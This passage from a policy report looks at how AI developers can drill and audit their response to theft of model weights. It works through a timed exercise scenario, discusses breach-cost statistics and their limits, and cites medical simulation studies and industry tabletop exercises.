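In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work, and took details about the design of the company's technology. The New York Times revealed this in July 2024. According to the newspaper, the hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but didn't tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

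OpenAI may have been right about the hacker, but a company can't easily judge this alone. The FBI can compare an intruder's methods and addresses with those in other cases, which OpenAI could not. Other developers also went without a warning that someone was interested in this sort of material for the 15 months between the staff meeting and the news story. The state laws wouldn't require a company to report the same intrusion today, because the hacker took ideas instead of weights and nobody was hurt.

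The 2026 Medicare case involved access to an online portal for Australia's public health insurance scheme, not stolen weights. The access took place on 18 June. OpenAI knew about it in August, and the Australian government was told on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

Between 44 and 74 of those days passed before OpenAI knew, depending on which day in August it found out, and between 10 and 40 passed afterwards. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of becoming aware would have informed the government one to five weeks sooner. Even then, the government would have heard nothing for at least 47 days, because more than half of the delay came before OpenAI knew.

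## Drills, and the evidence that they shorten response

A response plan depends on guesses about who will answer the phone, how long each switch takes and whether the deputy knows what they are allowed to order. A drill can replace some of these guesses with measured times. It is harder to establish whether drills make people respond faster to a real theft, and most published figures come from companies that sell security services.

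### Types of exercise

NIST's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) separates exercises, in which people respond to a simulated emergency, from tests, which measure whether a system works in conditions as close as possible to normal operation. A test might cut the power to a machine, or time a call tree, in which each person phones the next few on a list. The guide covers two kinds of exercise, tabletop and functional. Security teams also use walk-throughs and unannounced red-team tests, in which specialists imitate a real attacker.

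| Type | What people do | What it can test | What it can't test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-through | Read the plan together, step by step | Missing names, old phone numbers, steps in the wrong order | How long anything takes |
| Tabletop exercise | Talk through a scenario with a facilitator | Who decides, and whom they would notify | Detection, and whether the switches work |
| Functional exercise | Do their jobs in a simulated environment | Triage, decision and containment, with times | Whether staff would notice a theft they weren't expecting |
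| System test | Use a real switch or call tree against a time limit | Containment, and reaching people | Judgement |
| Unannounced red-team test | Respond to what looks like a real intruder | Every step from detection to containment | Harm that the red team isn't allowed to cause |

FEMA, the US emergency-management agency, defines "drill" more narrowly in its *Exercise Descriptions*, as a supervised activity that usually checks one function in one organisation. In everyday use, the word covers everything in the table.

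Tabletops are popular because they are cheap, but they provide little evidence of how fast a team would respond. A participant can say "we cut the cluster's traffic" in three seconds, however long the work itself would take. *EP 1110-2-13*, a US Army Corps of Engineers pamphlet on emergency plans for dams, describes tabletops as low-stress events with little attention to real time. A functional exercise puts people under time pressure and gives them few chances to stop and discuss. The Corps scheduled tabletops every year and functional exercises every four years, which would be far too infrequent for an AI developer whose staff and clusters change every few months.

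Grance and colleagues recommend training people first, then holding exercises, then running tests. They advise repeating these after any change to the organisation or the plan. US federal agencies must exercise or test their incident response at least once a year.

### A weight-theft drill in full

Suppose a developer runs a functional exercise on an isolated test cluster. The planners create a 1 TB file of random numbers to stand in for a model, and a script starts copying it to another company machine at 02:00, at a rate of 1,000 GB a day. The planners then release new facts, called injects, at set times. The players don't see the list of injects beforehand. CISA's *Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023) applies the same rule to tabletop exercises, where only the designated planners receive the list.

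| Time | What the players learn | What the plan expects |
|---|---|---|
| 03:00 | A backup account has read ten parts of the model, and outgoing traffic is unusual | The analyst acknowledges the alarm and checks the cable counter |
| 03:10 | The counter shows 49 GB of unexplained traffic | The analyst declares an incident |
| 03:20 | The storage log fails its consistency check against the witness's last root | The team saves both roots and relies on the cable counter |
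| 03:30 | The commander's phone goes to voicemail | The deputy takes over after five minutes |
| 03:45 | The approval for the reads carries the name of a storage engineer who is on the call | The team moves to a channel without the engineer, and someone else checks the engineer's work |
| 04:20 | A vice-president wants the cluster reconnected by 06:00 | The team refuses until two people from different departments approve |

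The planners deliberately don't specify why the log check failed. The cause could be an intruder or a crash, and an analyst will be tempted to find out which before doing anything else, even though the cable counter already justifies cutting the traffic.

A drill scenario is harder to handle when the suspect is an engineer on the response call. The engineer may be innocent, since a thief could have stolen their account, and may also be the only person awake who knows how to isolate the storage server. The planners should ask the engineer beforehand to play the part. Otherwise, the engineer may spend part of the night believing the company suspects them of theft.

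Here is one possible result:

| Moment | Time | Minutes since the previous one | Data gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying begins | 02:00 | | 0 |
| Alarm | 03:00 | 60 | 42 GB |
| Analyst acknowledges it | 03:06 | 6 | 46 GB |
| Analyst declares an incident | 03:31 | 25 | 63 GB |
| Deputy approves the cut | 03:58 | 27 | 82 GB |
| Traffic stops | 04:12 | 14 | 92 GB |
| Team reaches the receiving cloud provider | 04:40 | 28 | 92 GB |

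The analyst could have declared an incident at 03:10 but kept checking, then spent 11 minutes working out whether a crash had damaged the log. This delayed the declaration by 21 minutes in all. The team lost another 18 minutes by calling the commander repeatedly before trying the deputy. Without these two delays, the traffic would have stopped at 03:33 and 27 GB less data would have gone out.

The engineer also stayed on the call throughout and heard the deputy approve the cut. A real thief would have had 14 minutes to try another route or wipe a disk. This mistake doesn't show up in the recorded times, so a drill needs people observing it as well as timing it.

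Grance and colleagues recommend a debrief immediately after the drill and a written after-action report. For this drill, the report's recommendations might include a stricter trigger for declaring an incident, an automatic handover to the deputy and a second storage engineer on call. Each change needs an owner and a deadline so that the slow steps found in the drill get fixed.

While the drill runs, someone who isn't taking part should keep watching the real alarms. An insider who knows the date could otherwise use the drill as cover. The planners also need a code word that stops the drill at once if a real incident begins.

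### What to time, and why the slowest cases matter

Teams often report a single "response time" without saying when it starts or stops. For weight theft, four measures are useful:

- Time to acknowledge runs from the alarm until a person takes responsibility for it. An automatic reply doesn't count.
- Time to declare runs from the alarm until someone puts the response plan into action.
- Time to contain runs from the first byte that leaves to the last. In a drill, the planners know when the first byte left. In a real theft, investigators have to reconstruct it.
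- Time to notify runs from the moment someone has enough evidence to report until the outside recipient confirms receipt.

Averages of these times can mislead. Suppose one team contains nine thefts out of ten in 2 hours and the tenth in 26, while another always takes 5 hours. The first team has the better average, 4.4 hours, but if thieves copy 1,000 GB a day, it loses a complete 1 TB model one time in ten, while the second team never loses more than 21% of one. A developer should therefore record its slowest response and find out what caused it before trying to shorten typical ones.

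Slow cases are also easy to miss. If one response in ten is very slow, a company that runs four drills a year has a 66% chance of seeing none that year. It would need 22 drills for a 90% chance of seeing at least one. Few companies will hold 22 functional exercises a year, but they can easily run a call-tree test every other week at a random hour. These tests can reveal that an executive is unreachable, which is one of the likelier causes of a very slow response.

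In real intrusions, the median dwell time (how long an intruder is present before anyone detects them) was 14 days, up from 11, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, drew on more than 500,000 hours of its own investigations in 2025. It attributes the rise largely to a subset of intruders who stayed hidden for longer, often in devices at the edge of the network that produce few logs. It counts spies and insiders among those who try hardest to stay hidden, and both are plausible thieves of model weights. A repost on longform.social gives medians of 9 days when the victim detected the intrusion and 25 when an outsider reported it.

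These figures cover only intrusions that Mandiant investigated, and the company sells investigations and red-team tests. They also don't compare organisations that drill with those that don't. Still, at the rate in the drill, an intruder could copy a 1 TB model 14 times in 14 days. A team that practises only what happens after the alarm therefore leaves out the longer part of the incident, the time before it.

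### Testing the log by altering a copy

Developers should also test whether anyone would notice a change to the log. The planners first record the hash of the real log and leave it untouched. They then copy a day's entries to a separate machine, along with the witness's roots, and prepare several versions:

| Version | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | It passes |
| One old entry changed from 4.8 GB to 4.8 MB | It fails against the witness's root |
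| The last 50 entries removed | It fails, provided the checker has the newest root |
| Damaged by a simulated crash | It fails, and the analyst recognises that a crash is possible |
| A false entry added after a pretend takeover, with a valid tag | It passes, and the analyst still doesn't trust the entry |

The unchanged and crash-damaged versions are included to identify analysts who call everything tampering. The last version tests whether staff understand the log's limits, since the software is working correctly when it accepts the false entry.

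In a second stage, the planners feed an altered copy to the scheduled checker during an ordinary week, without telling the staff, and time how long a person takes to act. The drill may show that the check stopped running months ago, that the alert goes to a mailbox nobody reads, or that the recipient assumes it is a glitch. Staff can easily overlook a warning, as happened with Knight Capital's error emails. Even a working check can be slow. If it runs once a day, a change waits 12 hours on average before the check starts, and 500 GB could leave in that time.

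### Do organisations with tested plans respond faster?

The most direct comparison comes from the 2023 edition of the *Cost of a Data Breach Report*, in which IBM covered 553 organisations that had suffered a breach:

| What the organisation had | Days to identify the breach | Days to contain it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither a response team nor a tested plan | 216 | 90 | 306 |
| A response team only | 208 | 80 | 288 |
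| A tested plan only | 196 | 62 | 258 |
| Both | 194 | 58 | 252 |

The gap between the first row and the last is 54 days. IBM reports it as 19.4%, apparently by dividing by the midpoint of the two totals. It is 17.6% of the 306 days. Organisations with high levels of planning and testing also reported costs $1.49 million lower than those with low levels or none.

Drills explain at most part of the 54-day difference. Twenty-two of those days come from faster identification, and practising a response can't help much before anyone knows there is an incident. A drill might expose a broken alarm, which would explain part of the difference, but it is more likely that organisations that test their plans also spend more on monitoring. The 32 days saved in containment are better evidence that drills help, though the same organisations may also have had more staff and simpler networks.

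One result in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this kind of reasoning. The report lists 30 factors and the change in breach cost associated with each. Organisations with "quantum security tools" had costs about $197,000 below average, a slightly larger difference than for employee training ($192,000) or offensive security testing ($184,000). These tools mainly protect against future quantum computers, and no known quantum computer could break ordinary encryption at the time, so they probably saved very little in those breaches. Companies that buy them are presumably well funded and careful in general.

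IBM compared each factor with the average separately, and the 21 that lowered costs add up to $3.77 million, or 85% of the average breach cost of $4.44 million. The factors overlap, because the same companies tend to have many of them at once, so a company that adopted all 21 should not expect its breach costs to fall by 85%.

The 2025 edition doesn't include plan testing among its 30 factors, although IBM still recommends it there. Published summaries of the 2026 edition don't give a separate figure for tested plans either. Cycode's *What the IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report Means* (2026), from a company that sells software security tools, lists offensive security testing among the strongest cost reducers. Such testing is the closest item to a drill in Cycode's account, but it also finds flaws that developers can fix before an attack, so its benefit may not come from a faster response.

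According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), organisations took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and 64 to contain it. The total, 247 days, rose for the first time in five years. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) adds that breaches lasting more than 200 days cost $5.65 million on average, against $4.32 million for shorter ones, and cites this as a reason to hold tabletop exercises, which the law firm runs for clients. These figures don't show that tabletop exercises shorten breaches, and long breaches may cost more partly because they are more complicated to begin with.

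The method limits what anyone can conclude from either edition. According to IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach in the Benelux Rises* (2026), the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied breaches at 602 organisations for the 2026 edition. For the 2025 edition, researchers held 3,470 interviews and asked respondents to estimate costs by marking a point on a line. IBM warned that its sample wasn't scientific, that it leaned towards organisations with mature security programmes, and that factors it hadn't measured might explain the results. IBM also sells incident response services. The 2025 study covered breaches of roughly 3,000 to 114,000 personal records, which have little in common with the theft of one enormous file.

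Suppose, generously, that testing caused the whole 17.6% reduction and that the same reduction would apply to a theft lasting hours. The 10.5-hour response in the earlier example would then take about 8.6 hours, and the thief would get 36% of the model instead of 44%.

### Controlled studies and evidence from medicine

A fair test would randomly assign organisations to run drills or not, then time their responses to real breaches. No published study appears to have done this. Such a study would be hard to run because breaches are rare, companies keep the details secret, and few would agree to go without drills for an experiment.

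A large developer could run a smaller randomized trial among its own on-call teams. Half the teams, chosen at random, would hold drills in the spring and the other half in the autumn, with an unannounced test for everyone in the summer. Random assignment among teams with the same alarms, tools and budget would remove most of the selection problem. The result would be imprecise with only ten or so teams, and it would measure responses to staged thefts, but it would be better evidence than a comparison between rich companies and poor ones.

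Hospitals can study drills more easily because emergencies are common and staff already record the times. Ajmi and colleagues reported in 2019 that after a Norwegian stroke centre introduced regular simulations and a revised protocol, the median time from arrival to clot-dissolving treatment fell from 27 minutes to 13. In a 2009 study by Siassakos and colleagues, a maternity unit introduced team training for emergencies, including umbilical cord prolapse, in which the cord slips out ahead of the baby. The median time from diagnosis of a prolapse to delivery fell from 25 minutes to 14.5.

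Each study compared a single hospital before and after the simulations, so the results don't reflect differences between careful and careless hospitals. But other things may have changed over the same period, and the stroke centre also changed its protocol, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the simulations.

The results from stroke teams probably transfer best to decision and containment, because security teams also need people to arrive quickly, know their roles and act without waiting for a senior colleague. The results transfer poorly to detection and triage. Stroke teams reinforce what they practise by treating real patients all the time, whereas most security analysts will never see a theft of weights. An intruder can also forge evidence and listen in on the team, which makes detection and triage harder to practise realistically. In the worked drill, halving the time for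 decision and containment from 41 minutes to about 20 would keep 14 GB from leaving.

### What drills miss

People who know a drill is coming charge their phones, reread the plan and stay near their desks, so response times in announced drills are close to the best the team can do. Planners can give a window of several weeks instead of a date, and compare the results of announced and unannounced drills. If the team acknowledges alarms in 5 minutes when warned and 40 when not, the plan should assume 40.

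Unannounced tests have a drawback too, because analysts may assume that a convincing alarm is just a test. With four tests a year and one real theft in ten years, an analyst who always assumes this will be right 40 times out of 41. Staff therefore need a firm rule to treat each alarm as real until a planner tells them otherwise, and the planners shouldn't tell them until after containment.

Drills can teach a team to solve only one problem. If every drill begins with a stolen password, the team may get very fast at disabling accounts, which doesn't help with a compromised inference server. The people who wrote the plan also tend to write scenarios that the plan can handle, so someone else should choose the thief's route. A red team should be free to change course when the defenders respond.

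Nobody loses money in a simulated shutdown, so a drill can't fully reproduce the hesitation someone feels before stopping a profitable service. A planned shutdown of a small part of the real service at a quiet time comes closer, and it also shows how long a restart takes.

A one-evening exercise will also miss failures that develop over days, such as OpenAI's failure to pass on what its on-call staff knew about the agents' message board. Planners could test for this by giving Friday's shift a clue and asking Monday's incident leaders what they know about it.

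### Exercises in the AI industry

CISA held two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents with industry in 2024. The first, in June, lasted four hours and brought together more than 50 experts from government and companies. The second followed in September. CISA used the lessons in its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, a guide to sharing information about incidents. Tabletops are good at revealing who doesn't know whom to call, so such a guide is a reasonable result. But it isn't evidence that anyone would respond faster, and CISA does not appear to have published response times from before and after the exercises.

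There is very little public evidence on recent exercises. No AI developer appears to have published results, including containment time, from a 2025 or 2026 drill simulating the theft of model weights. Developers publish security certifications and some outside evaluations of their models, but *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) found little evidence that outside assurance covers company-wide controls or compliance with developers' own safety frameworks.

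Real incidents have been more informative. OpenAI's published timeline of its response on 19 July, for example, is more useful than a statement that a company holds regular exercises. Developers could publish similar times from drills without revealing their alarm limits or network layout. A table with the number of drills, the share announced in advance, and the median and slowest containment times would be enough. Developers would also need to say who chose the scenarios, because a company can improve its times by making the drills easier.

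### Internal audit

The team that runs the response has an interest in a good result. Internal auditors can provide a more independent check, because they work inside the company but report to its board. Gomez and colleagues divide the work these auditors could do into audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance. System audits matter most for weight theft, because testing how a model behaves does nothing to stop someone from copying it. These audits examine whether the logs capture the relevant events, whether monitoring produces alerts that people can act on, and whether responders can contain an incident under real conditions.

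Governance audits are cheaper but can give false comfort. Before its 2017 breach, the US credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, yet it left known flaws unrepaired and attackers exploited them. Confirming that a weight-theft plan exists shows very little about whether it would work. An auditor learns more by picking a switch from the plan and asking the person on duty to use it on a test cluster.

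Auditors could also choose the date and scenario of a drill, take the times from a log that the response team can't edit, and check three months later whether anyone made the promised repairs. They shouldn't audit controls they recently helped design.

Who employs the auditors affects both their independence and the risk of leaks. An outside firm may look more independent, but it would need to see alarm limits, containment switches and perhaps the map of the weights, all of which would help a thief. It may also want to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. For weight theft, the specialists could design the attack and judge the response while employees handle the most sensitive records. This arrangement takes more coordination, and Gomez and colleagues analysed the options without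 testing any of them.

High-risk areas usually get an audit once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit could miss two releases in a row. They suggest more frequent audits after serious incidents, and rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks. Even a rapid review would have been too slow to inform OpenAI's decision to resume its cyber tests on 7 July, two days after it took the compromised package server offline. Audits can check whether a company is ready for its on-duty staff to make such decisions.
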